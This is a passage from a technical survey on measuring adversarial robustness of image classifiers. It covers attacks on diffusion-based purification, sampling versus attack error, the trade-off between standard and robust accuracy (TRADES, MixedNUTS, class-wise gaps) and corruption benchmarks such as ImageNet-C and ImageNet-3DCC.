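Better gradients alone lowered the score by 7 points, and switching from Auto-PGD to PGD alone would have raised it by almost 4, but the two changes together lowered it by 23.8. An evaluator who had compared the attacks using the old gradients would therefore have kept Auto-PGD, even though PGD was stronger with the better gradients. Lee and Kim recommend PGD for purification defences, but Auto-PGD may still be suitable, since Du and colleagues reached 45.69% with it.

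When Li and colleagues ran Lee and Kim's attack, it gave 51.13%. Their own attack, with exact gradients and other changes, lowered the score by another 5.3 points. Doubling the number of draws then gave 45.64%, and separately doubling the number of steps gave 46.16%. Neither made a clear difference, so this kind of attack seems to have reached its limit, although a different kind might still do better. Exact gradients are not enough on their own, since *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also used them and measured 55.96%. Li and colleagues criticise another exact-gradient evaluation, which gave 53.52%, for using too few steps or draws.

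Nie and colleagues had checked their attack in several sensible ways, but none revealed the problem. Accuracy under attack stopped falling after five draws, and it barely changed when they made the denoising steps ten times smaller. In a simple one-dimensional example, the adjoint gradient approached the known answer as the steps shrank. Accuracy was 85.42% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and they took this as evidence against gradient masking. Averaging more draws reduces random error in a gradient but not an error that all the draws share. Square Attack probably struggled too, because it keeps or rejects each change by comparing classifier scores that vary from run to run.

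The weak attack also made randomness look more protective than it was, because most of the apparent benefit came from obstructing the attack. When Nie and colleagues replaced random denoising with a deterministic version, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison with their stronger attack and found 45.83% for random denoising and 41.21% for deterministic.

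DiffPure kept one advantage: it isn't trained against any particular attack. In the main tests by Li and colleagues, a leading network adversarially trained only against l-infinity attacks scored 70.72% at the usual l-infinity budget, compared with 42.2% for a faster version of DiffPure. Under l2 attacks with a budget of 1.0, the network scored 28.98% and the faster DiffPure 60.8%.

### Two errors of different sizes

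Let $\hat A$ be the reported score, $A$ the score that the same attack would give on all the test images, and $R$ the true robust accuracy. The total error is then

$$\hat A - R = \underbrace{(\hat A - A)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{(A - R)}_{\text{attack error}}.$$

Testing more images reduces sampling error, which can make measured robust accuracy too high or too low, but it doesn't reduce the error from a weak attack, which can only make it too high. If Nie and colleagues had attacked all 10,000 images in the same way, they would probably still have reported about 70%, with a misleadingly small margin of error.

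Even if Lee and Kim had drawn a completely different set of 512 images, the 95% margin on the difference between the two scores would be only 5.9 points, about a quarter of the 23.8-point drop. The drop turned DiffPure's lead of 5.4 points over the best comparable adversarially trained network into a deficit of about 18. Sampling error does matter for the later scores of 46.84%, 45.83% and 45.69%, which are too close together to show which attack is strongest.

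### Dividing a fixed computing budget

Both errors are tempting because these attacks take a lot of computation, which researchers can reduce by approximating the gradient, taking fewer steps, averaging fewer draws or attacking fewer images. Papers from 2026 have mostly strengthened the attack but still test on a small subset of images. *NADD* (2026) averages over 20 draws and reports robust accuracy on 512 images, citing the computation required. *AMRM-Pure* uses 200 steps, 20 draws and an exact-gradient method from 2025 papers, but it uses AutoAttack with full gradients when comparing its defence with adversarially trained networks. That comparison may overstate the purifier's robustness, because AutoAttack was 17 points weaker than PGD in Lee and Kim's tests of DiffPure.

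If $b$ is the attack error and $p$ the accuracy under the attack, the typical size of the total error is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The full attack on 512 images takes about 205 million passes through the diffusion model, enough to cover all 10,000 test images with 200 steps and one draw per step. If this weaker attack overstates robustness by 5.3 points, the gap between the two attacks that Li and colleagues compared, the total error would be at least 5.3 points, compared with 2.2 for a fully effective attack on 512 images. Researchers should therefore make the attack strong enough before they add images.

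Evaluators can find out how strong an attack needs to be by running it on a small pilot set and increasing the steps and draws until the score stops falling. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) did this for two purifiers that protect AI agents reading web pages. Continuing the attack on 20 pages lowered accuracy by 2.5 points for one purifier and by 15 points (interval 2.5 to 30) for the other. This showed that the attack on the second purifier had stopped too early, but 20 pages were too few to measure the effect precisely.

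After that, new images are a better use of computation than repeated runs. Li and colleagues attacked the same 512 images three times. If their ±1.27 is the standard deviation between runs, the average of three runs has a standard error of about 1.9 points for new images. A single run on 1,536 different images would have taken the same computation and reduced the standard error to 1.3 points.

Using fewer denoising steps reduces the computation even further. With deterministic denoising, Li and colleagues measured 41.21% for 100 steps and 42.16% for five. Attacking the five-step version takes one twentieth of the computation, so the passes needed to attack 512 images at 100 steps would cover the whole test set at five.

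### Gaussian noise and a filter

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, June 2026) describes a defence that follows the same pattern as DiffPure with much simpler parts. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 46 on the 0–255 pixel scale, then smooths the image repeatedly with a bilateral filter. This filter preserves edges by averaging nearby pixels while giving little weight to those of a different colour. The classifier is also trained adversarially, with the noise and filters in place.

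| Network | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, no preprocessing | 90.12% | 64.40% | – |
| WideResNet-28-10, noise and filters | 90.52% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WideResNet-82-12, noise and filters | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |
| Best network of Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |

Stalder and colleagues rank their largest network second under AutoAttack and third overall. It scores 74.32% under AutoAttack, behind MeanSparse at 75.28%. But standard AutoAttack is designed for models that always give the same answer for a given input, so the network's averaged score of 73.00% is more relevant. That score is 0.71 points below that of Bartoldson and colleagues' network, although Stalder and colleagues claim a gain of 0.6 points over the previous best in their paper's summary.

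They also produced the ranking themselves. When Bunzel counted the entries on RobustBench in July, none were from 2026, and RobustBench's rules exclude randomised models anyway.

The paper does not state how many images AutoAttack was run on. All eight standard AutoAttack scores it reports for its own adversarially trained networks are multiples of 0.04 points, which suggests 2,500 images. The 95% margin of error relative to the full test set would then be about 1.5 points, larger than either the claimed lead or the deficit. The scores also come from single training runs, because training took too much compute to repeat.

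The comparison on WideResNet-28-10 is stronger evidence that the preprocessing helps. The two networks had the same training apart from the noise and filters, and the gain of 6.5 points under averaged gradients is too large to be sampling error. The attack may still be too weak and overstate the gain. On a small network without adversarial training, the defence's accuracy fell from 47.3% under a 10-step attack without averaging to 30.8% under a 50-step attack that averaged two draws.

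Stalder and colleagues also designed an attack on their defence that leaves out the noise and passes only the filtered image to the classifier. They argue that this image is the true average of the preprocessor's outputs, because the noise averages to zero. That would hold for a linear filter, but a bilateral filter's weights depend on the colours it receives, so noise can shift its average output. The defence still improved robustness under this attack on the two smaller architectures, but they don't report results for the largest network. They suspect that gradient masking by the filter explains part of the gain at larger budgets.

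A stronger test would be feasible. One hundred passes of the filter take less than 0.1% of the computation needed for one pass through the largest network, so an attack with 200 steps, 20 draws and exact gradients would need only about 4,000 passes per image, a hundredth of the number for DiffPure.

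## The standard accuracy given up for robustness

The most robust CIFAR-10 networks label about 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, while the best standardly trained networks reach 99.5%. The difference is larger on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Researchers disagree about whether these extra mistakes are unavoidable for robust classifiers or caused by current training methods.

### Natural and boundary error

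Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error, the share of images a classifier fails under attack, into two parts. *Natural error* is the share it gets wrong without any attack. *Boundary error* is the share it gets right, but only until an allowed perturbation pushes the image across the boundary to another class:

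$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

In the earlier count of 10,000 test images, the natural errors are the images the classifier got wrong without any attack, and the boundary errors are those it got wrong only when they were attacked.

TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues derived from this split, has one term for each part:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L\big(f(x),\, y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

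The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second compares the network's output for that image with its output for the worst perturbed version, without using the label. The weight $\beta$ (written $1/\lambda$ in the paper) sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. If $\beta$ were very large, the loss would be lowest for a network that gives every image the same output, which no attack could change.

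Zhang and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with different weights. Some of their results, with the two errors calculated from the accuracies:

| Weight β | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 8.69% | 64.78% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 12.09% | 46.41% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 12.99% | 42.33% |
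| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 14.78% | 37.00% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 16.18% | 34.15% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 18.28% | 31.08% |

As the weight increases, the network gains less robust accuracy for each point of standard accuracy it loses. The gain is 4.4 points between weights of 0.1 and 0.4, but less than half a point between 3 and 5. These robust accuracies are somewhat too high because they were measured with a 20-step attack. The same attack gave 56.61% for the larger TRADES network that scores 53.08% on RobustBench.

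### An example in which the two goals conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a two-class task in which no classifier can do well on both standard and robust accuracy. Each input has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and indicates the right class 95% of the time, and many weak features, each almost pure noise.

Suppose there are 10,000 independent weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the right class. One feature alone gives the right answer only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000, however, has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it gives the right answer more than 99% of the time. A classifier should therefore use this average to achieve high standard accuracy.

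An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can move each weak feature's average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the classifier that relies on the weak features wrong more than 99% of the time. The same change only lowers the strong feature from a value of 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses the strong feature alone scores 95% with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that nothing in between escapes the conflict. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the classifier has a standard error of $e$, then

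$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,e.$$

With $p = 0.95$, inputs with a correct strong feature are 19 times as common as inputs with a misleading one, so the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. The bound holds because the attack makes an input of class A with a correct strong feature look just like an unaltered input of class B with a misleading one. The classifier has to give both the same label, so it must misclassify the unaltered input to classify the attacked one correctly.

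More training data would not help here, because the conflict lies in the task itself. The open question is whether photographs resemble this task.

### Separable classes and limited data

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. They measured the l-infinity distance from each CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest training image of a different class. The smallest such distance was 0.212, and the smallest between a test image and a training image of different classes was 0.220. Moving two images toward each other by 0.031 each (about 8/255) closes a gap of only 0.062. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the classes overlap.

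If classes are this far apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class containing the nearest image is both robust and accurate. A perturbed image of a frog is at most 0.031 from the original and at least 0.181 from every image of another class, so it is still classified as a frog. Yang and colleagues prove that such a classifier exists for any classes separated by at least twice the budget. They found enough separation in three other datasets, after removing a handful of duplicates and very noisy images from two of them.

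But constructing this classifier requires knowing every image that belongs to each class, including the test images. A new image of a frog may be far from every frog image in the training set. The proof shows that a good classifier exists, but not how to learn it from 50,000 examples. The proof also treats the original label as correct for every perturbed image, although some perturbations within 8/255 change what people see.

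The experiments of Yang and colleagues suggest that learning is the bottleneck. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of the training images correctly but only 83.51% of the test images. Under a 10-step attack, it scored about 93% on the training images and 43.51% on the test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to make it generalise better, raised both standard and robust test accuracy for TRADES. At a weight of 3, standard accuracy rose from 85.55% to 86.43% and robust accuracy from 46.63% to 49.01%. For plain adversarial training, dropout raised standard accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy.

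*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how a shortage of data can create the conflict even if a perfect solution exists. If the true rule is $y = x_1$ and a linear model $y = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$ has no relevant training data yet, training that prefers small weights sets both weights to 0. Adding one correctly labelled example, $x = (1, 1)$ with $y = 1$, changes both to 0.5, the smallest weights that fit it. The first weight is now closer to its true value of 1, but the second has moved away from its true value of 0. If $x_2$ has more than three times the variance of $x_1$ in the test data, the correct example makes the model worse overall. Training on perturbed images can lower standard accuracy in the same way.

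If this explanation is right, more data should shrink the loss of standard accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss tended to shrink as they enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set. Their remedy, robust self-training, uses a standard model's predictions on extra unlabelled images to guide the robust model. It improved both standard and robust accuracy over ordinary adversarial training at every training-set size they tried. The leaderboard results also fit, since extra real images raised both scores of one large network by 6 to 9 points.

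Tsipras and colleagues had instead found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it only as the training set grew. The loss in standard accuracy may therefore first grow and then shrink with more data, but nobody has shown that it reaches zero. Bartoldson and colleagues' network, trained on 300 million synthetic images, still has a standard accuracy of only 93.68%.

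### The gap across 186 robust models

Papers on robust networks seldom report how well the same architecture does after ordinary training. A reader who sees a standard accuracy of 84% can't tell whether robustness has taken two points or ten. In VanillaBench (July 2026), Bunzel subtracted the accuracy of several standardly trained references from that of all 186 robust models on RobustBench. These are the average differences in percentage points:

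| Leaderboard | Models | Against the best model | Against a matched architecture | Exact matches only | Ten most robust, against the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 | −5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 | −5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 | −21.2 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 | −13.1 |

The averages include many old or unusual models. For example, the small CIFAR-10 network with a certificate has a standard accuracy of only 44.73% and alone widens the first average gap by about 0.4 points. The ten most robust models on each leaderboard are a better guide to how much standard accuracy is now lost for robustness. Their standard accuracy is 5.7 to 21.2 points below that of the best standard model and 4.6 to 15.1 points below that of the median one.

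The accuracy gap between robust models and the best standard model mixes the effect of robustness with the effect of far more training data, especially on ImageNet, where 29 of the 30 robust models reportedly used no additional data. Bunzel also lists the best standard model trained without extra data, but the figures are identical to those for all models: 99.50% on CIFAR-10, 96.08% on CIFAR-100 and 91.00% on ImageNet. At least the ImageNet figure can't be right, because Bunzel identifies that model as CoCa, which was trained on billions of images outside ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure also equals the published score of a vision transformer pretrained on about 300 million outside images. Bunzel took the extra-data labels from the website Papers with Code and warns that they may be unreliable.

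Matching architectures removes part of this problem, but 94 of the 184 matches are approximate because nobody has published a standard accuracy for the exact network. For example, Bunzel compares WideResNet-70-16 with WideResNet-40-8, which has an accuracy of 95.34% on CIFAR-10. Bunzel seems to have mistakenly used this CIFAR-10 figure for CIFAR-100 as well. The MeanSparse network has a standard accuracy of 75.13% on CIFAR-100 and a listed gap of 20.21 points, which implies a reference of 95.34%. Measured against the 80.75% that Bunzel gives for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, the gap would be 5.6 points. The average gap of 17.5 points is therefore probably too large. The average for exact matches, 14.0 points, avoids this error but is based on ten models.

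Bunzel mentions only two robust models that beat their matched reference, by 0.40 points on the CIFAR-10 l2 leaderboard and by 0.39 on ImageNet. The paper's text contains a third, MeanSparse, which leads by 0.17 points on the l2 leaderboard. Both l2 leads depend on approximate matches, since every exactly matched l2 model trails its reference by at least 0.84 points. The ImageNet match is exact, but Bunzel preferred older training recipes for the ImageNet references even where newer ones existed, so a better-trained standard network might erase that lead.

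The comparison is cleaner when the same laboratory trains both kinds of network on the same images. Zhang and colleagues measured 95.29% for a WideResNet-34-10 with standard training and 84.92% or 88.64% with TRADES, depending on the weight given to robustness in the loss. Yang and colleagues found 93.81% for standard training and 83.51% to 85.55% for adversarial training and TRADES. These losses of about 7 to 10 points are close to Bunzel's matched average for l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10. More recent robust networks lose less, but many were trained on millions of synthetic images that were not used for the standard networks they are compared with. Training the standard networks on those images too might raise their accuracy and widen the gap again.

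### Mixing a robust and a standard network

Some of the lost accuracy can be recovered without any new training. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, run a standard and a robust network side by side and mix their class probabilities:

$$p_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{standard}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}, \qquad \alpha \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Even under attack, robust networks tend to be much more confident in their correct answers than in their mistakes, while standard networks are often extremely confident in wrong answers. MixedNUTS therefore gives the standard network's top class a probability of 1, regardless of that network's confidence, and transforms the robust network's scores so that confident answers become more confident and doubtful ones less confident. When the networks disagree, MixedNUTS uses the robust network's answer only if its top class leads by enough.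 If the standard network's top class is the robust network's runner-up, the lead must be at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$.

With $\alpha = 0.6$, the required lead is about 0.67. On an unaltered picture of a deer, the robust network gives "frog" 0.45 and "deer" 0.40, while the standard network predicts "deer". The mix gives "frog" 0.27 and "deer" 0.64, correcting the robust network's mistake. On an attacked picture of a frog, the standard network again predicts "deer", but the robust network gives "frog" 0.85 and "deer" 0.10. The mix gives "frog" 0.51 and "deer" 0.46, so it correctly predicts "frog". With $\alpha$ below one half, the mix would always make the same prediction as the standard network and be just as easy to fool.

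| Dataset | Robust network alone, standard / robust | MixedNUTS, standard / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% / 42.67% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% |

The mix recovers the most standard accuracy on CIFAR-100, where robust networks lose the most. It gains 7.86 points there and loses 0.87 points of robust accuracy. Bai and colleagues attacked the mix with a version of AutoAttack built for it, which matters because a probability fixed at 1 gives an attack no useful gradient. Part of the gain comes from the additional images used to train the standard networks rather than from the mixing. Running both networks also takes at least 25% more computation than running the robust one alone.

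MixedNUTS lets users shift the balance between standard and robust accuracy later by changing a few parameters, whereas TRADES requires training a new network for each weight. In a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, MixedNUTS gave better combinations of the two accuracies than TRADES networks trained with four different weights.

### Comparing models on two scores

A scatter plot with standard accuracy on one axis and robust accuracy on the other shows which models are worth considering. If another model lies both further right and higher up, a model is beaten on both scores and nobody has a reason to choose it on accuracy alone. These CIFAR-10 models are listed with the lowest robust accuracy reported for each:

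| Model | Standard | Robust | Beaten on both scores by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% | none |
| Standardly trained | 94.78% | 0.00% | MixedNUTS |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | none |
| MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| Peng and colleagues | 93.27% | 71.07% | Bartoldson and colleagues, MeanSparse |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 92.23% | 66.56% | all the other robust models |

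The choice of attack can affect whether a model is beaten. If MeanSparse were judged by its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, no model in this table would beat it. A standardly trained network with 99.5% accuracy on unaltered images would also be unbeaten, because no robust model comes close to that accuracy.

The plot doesn't show whether MixedNUTS or Bartoldson and colleagues' network is better overall. Some papers average standard and robust accuracy to settle such cases, as *Robust Alignment* (2026) does to rank training methods. But the average can hide differences between networks. In the TRADES results above, for example, weights of 2 and 3 give almost the same average, 66.72% and 66.75%, although the network trained with a weight of 3 is 1.4 points less accurate on unaltered images and 1.45 points more accurate under attack.

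The average also contains an assumption about how often attacks happen. If an attacker alters a share $q$ of all images, a model with standard accuracy $S$ and robust accuracy $R$ classifies a share

$$(1-q)\,S + q\,R$$

correctly. The plain average is the case $q = 0.5$, in which every second image is an attack. Model B, the more robust of two, makes fewer errors than model A only if $q$ exceeds

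$$q^* = \frac{S_A - S_B}{(S_A - S_B) + (R_B - R_A)}.$$

If 100 of 10,000 images are attacked, the standardly trained network in the table makes about 617 errors and Bartoldson and colleagues' robust network makes about 652. If 200 are attacked, the standard network makes about 712 errors and the robust one about 672. The two networks make the same number of errors when about 1.5% of the images are attacked.

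| Model A | Model B | Break-even share of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standardly trained, 94.78% | Bartoldson and colleagues | 1.5% |
| Best standard model, 99.50% | Bartoldson and colleagues | 7.3% |
| Standardly trained, 94.78% | Mądry and colleagues | 14.8% |
| MixedNUTS | Bartoldson and colleagues | 27.4% |

(The second row assumes that the best standard model has no robust accuracy.)

Bartoldson and colleagues' network has a higher plain average of standard and robust accuracy than MixedNUTS, at 83.7% to 82.5%. If only one image in ten is attacked, MixedNUTS is more accurate overall, at 92.6% to 91.7%. Yang and colleagues argue that attacks are rare in ordinary use, since a self-driving car, for example, will mostly see normal street signs. This favours standard accuracy, but the harm done by errors under attack can outweigh it. If such an error does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary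 one, the break-even share of attacked images in the first row falls from 1.5% to about one in 6,700. The share of attacks may also depend on the model, since attackers have more reason to try when they expect to succeed.

### Uneven robustness across classes

Both scores are averages over classes, and adversarial training affects some classes far more than others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained the same small architecture on CIFAR-10 with and without attacks. Their results for the two hardest and the two easiest classes were:

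| Class | Standard training, standard accuracy | Adversarial training, standard accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Automobile | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 23.5 percentage points on cats and 4.3 on automobiles. The network's overall robust accuracy of about 44% is not representative of either class. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that robust accuracy differs by 40 to 50 points between the best and worst classes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and by up to 80 points on ImageNet.

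Xu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes hard classes even harder. They support this with a simple model of two classes, one more spread out than the other. Robust training moves the boundary towards the spread-out class, which then has more errors, while the compact class has fewer. On CIFAR-10, however, errors rose even for automobiles, from 1.8% to 6.1%, a factor of 3.4, which is slightly more than the factor of 3.1 for cats. The gap between the two classes grew much wider in percentage points but hardly changed as a ratio of errors. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also found differences between classes in normally trained networks, and adversarial training tended to widen them.

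The choice of measure matters just as much when comparing robust networks with one another. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) examined 17 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench's l2 leaderboard. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of them and dogs in the other four, so the pattern probably comes from the images more than from any one training method. They also report that more robust networks have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. But their Gini coefficients, which measure relative inequality, suggest the opposite, since the five networks with the highest overall scores have the five lowest coefficients. The scores are estimated lower bounds on the perturbation needed to change an answer, computed with generated images, and are not accuracies under attack.

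Training can make robust accuracy more even across classes. The method in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) made cats and deer considerably more robust on CIFAR-10 but slightly lowered robust accuracy for some of the strongest classes.

Measuring accuracy on each class also takes more test images than measuring overall accuracy. The full CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class, which gives a 95% margin of error of about three points at 50% accuracy. A random subset of 512 images has about 51 per class and a margin of 14 points. RobustBench's ImageNet subset averages five images per class, too few for a useful estimate of accuracy on any single class.

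## Corrupted images, new test sets and human judgement

Robust accuracy measures how well a classifier performs under attack. Images can also be blurred, noisy or foggy without an attack, and new photographs can differ from the test images in many other ways. Researchers have built separate benchmarks for these problems and also call them robustness benchmarks, so a paper that reports "robustness" may not have tested any attacks.

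### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C by damaging the ImageNet validation images in 15 ways, known as *common corruptions*:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
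| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severity levels, so each photograph has 75 corrupted versions. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to the CIFAR test images, which gives 750,000 pictures per dataset. These pictures come from only 10,000 originals, so a CIFAR-10-C score is far less precise than a score on 750,000 independent pictures would be.

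Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a network handles corruptions it has not seen. They supply four other corruptions for tuning, including speckle noise and spattered mud or rain. They allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, even though some closely resemble the test corruptions.

CIFAR-10-C is still in use. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (November 2026) trains simple classifiers on the internal features of large image models using clean CIFAR-10 images, then tests the classifiers on the corrupted images.

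### Mean accuracy and mean corruption error

The simplest score is the average accuracy over all corruptions $c$ and severities $s$:

$$\text{mean accuracy} = \frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5} \text{accuracy}_{c,s}$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich use a different score for ImageNet-C. For each corruption, they divide the network's error rates $E_{s,c}$ by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, and then average the 15 results. This gives the *mean corruption error* (mCE):

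$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\text{CE}_c$$

Lower is better, and AlexNet itself scores 100%. The division keeps corruptions that are hard for every network from dominating the result. It can also separate two networks that have the same mean accuracy. Suppose that there were only two corruptions, with these error rates averaged over the severities:

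| | Noise | Brightness | Mean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90% | 50% | 30% | 100% |
| Network A | 60% | 40% | 50% | 73.3% |
| Network B | 75% | 25% | 50% | 66.7% |

Network B scores better because it halves AlexNet's errors on brightness, where AlexNet made relatively few.

A network can also lower its mCE just by being more accurate on all images. To correct for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each network's error on clean images before dividing, which gives the *relative* mCE. ResNet-50 had an error of 23.9% on clean images, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, and an mCE of 76.7%. Its relative mCE was 105.0%, so corruptions raised its error slightly more than they raised AlexNet's. Some larger networks did better on both measures. ResNeXt-101, for example, had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

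### Averages and worst cases

An image that a network labels correctly in 60 of its 75 corrupted versions counts as 0.8 of a correct image in the mean accuracy. It would count as zero if only the worst version mattered, as in robust accuracy. The best network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10-C leaderboard has a mean accuracy of 92.78%, so it mislabels 5.4 of an image's 75 versions on average. The share of images it labels correctly in all 75 versions could be anywhere from zero to 92.78%.

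Every network is tested on the same corrupted images, which are fixed in advance, so neither a weak attack nor gradient masking can inflate the score. However, the average gives every corruption and severity equal weight, even though a real camera might often be used in fog but never behind frosted glass.

A defence that fails against adversarial attacks can still make a network more robust to ordinary disturbances. Other researchers had already broken the defence called adversarial logit pairing, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found that with it, a network changed its answer 41% less often between neighbouring frames of slightly altered images.

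### RobustBench's corruption leaderboards

Besides its adversarial leaderboards, RobustBench has one for corruptions on each of the three datasets. It ranks networks by mean accuracy, which it also labels "robust accuracy", although no attack is involved. Compressed networks by Diffenderfer and colleagues lead both CIFAR tables, and a vision transformer by Tian and colleagues leads on ImageNet. These are some of the entries that Croce and colleagues list:

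| Leaderboard | Network | Standard accuracy | Mean accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Diffenderfer and colleagues | 96.56% | 92.78% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Rebuffi and colleagues, trained against l2 | 95.74% | 88.23% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Rebuffi and colleagues, trained against l-infinity | 92.23% | 82.82% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Standardly trained | 94.78% | 73.46% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Diffenderfer and colleagues | 79.93% | 71.08% |
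| ImageNet-C | Tian and colleagues | 81.38% | 67.55% |
| ImageNet-C | Standardly trained ResNet-50 | 76.72% | 39.48% |
| ImageNet-C | Salman and colleagues, trained against l-infinity | 68.64% | 36.09% |

On CIFAR-10-C, both adversarially trained networks beat the network with standard training by a wide margin. On ImageNet-C, the adversarially trained network loses 32.6 points of accuracy to corruption, compared with 37.2 for the standard ResNet-50, but its clean accuracy is so much lower that it is still less accurate on corrupted images. Tian and colleagues' lead is partly due to a different architecture, since the best ResNet-50 in the table reaches only 53.28%.

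An average over 15 corruptions can hide large failures on individual ones. Croce and colleagues give an example using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest fog. The standardly trained network scores 74.4%, while three networks trained against l-infinity attacks score 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10-C on average, but the standard network would be a better choice for foggy images.

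An error in RobustBench's evaluation code once affected its ImageNet-C ranking. The corrupted images are already 224 by 224 pixels, but the code enlarged them to 256 by 256 and then cropped them to the central 224 by 224. The networks therefore received only about 77% of each picture's area, slightly magnified. When the maintainers removed this step in May 2022, the first and second entries swapped places. The newest networks in the documentation's corruption tables date from 2022, so these tables are a poor guide to the best current networks.

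### Corruptions that follow the scene's depth

In the same month, RobustBench added a second set of corrupted ImageNet images, ImageNet-3DCC. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) had criticised ImageNet-C for ignoring the depth of a scene. Its motion blur, for instance, smears near and distant objects equally, but when a real camera moves, nearby objects smear more.

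Their version uses the distance $d(x)$ from the camera to whatever each pixel $x$ shows. For fog, they mix the original colour $R(x)$ with the colour of the fog $A$:

$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,\big(1 - t(x)\big), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how thick the fog is. With $\beta = 0.1$ per metre, an object 5 metres away keeps 61% of its own colour and one 30 metres away keeps only 5%. ImageNet photographs don't include distances, so Kar and colleagues estimate them with another neural network.

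ImageNet-3DCC has 12 corruptions, again at five severities. Nine use the scene's geometry, including focusing on near or distant objects, light from a flash, and video compression during a simulated camera movement. The other three are low-light noise, sensor noise and a reduced number of colours. To check realism, Kar and colleagues refocused 200 images twice, once with their method and once with commercial effects software. A network that estimates surface directions was tested on both versions, and its errors on them had a correlation of 0.80. This is evidence that the focus effects are realistic, although both versions were artificial.

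Croce and colleagues added ImageNet-3DCC partly because networks may have become too closely adapted to ImageNet-C. Results from Kar and colleagues give this some support. Combining two popular training methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, improved the mCE much more on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-3DCC. But networks that did well on one set generally did well on the other, and RobustBench still sorts the table by ImageNet-C.

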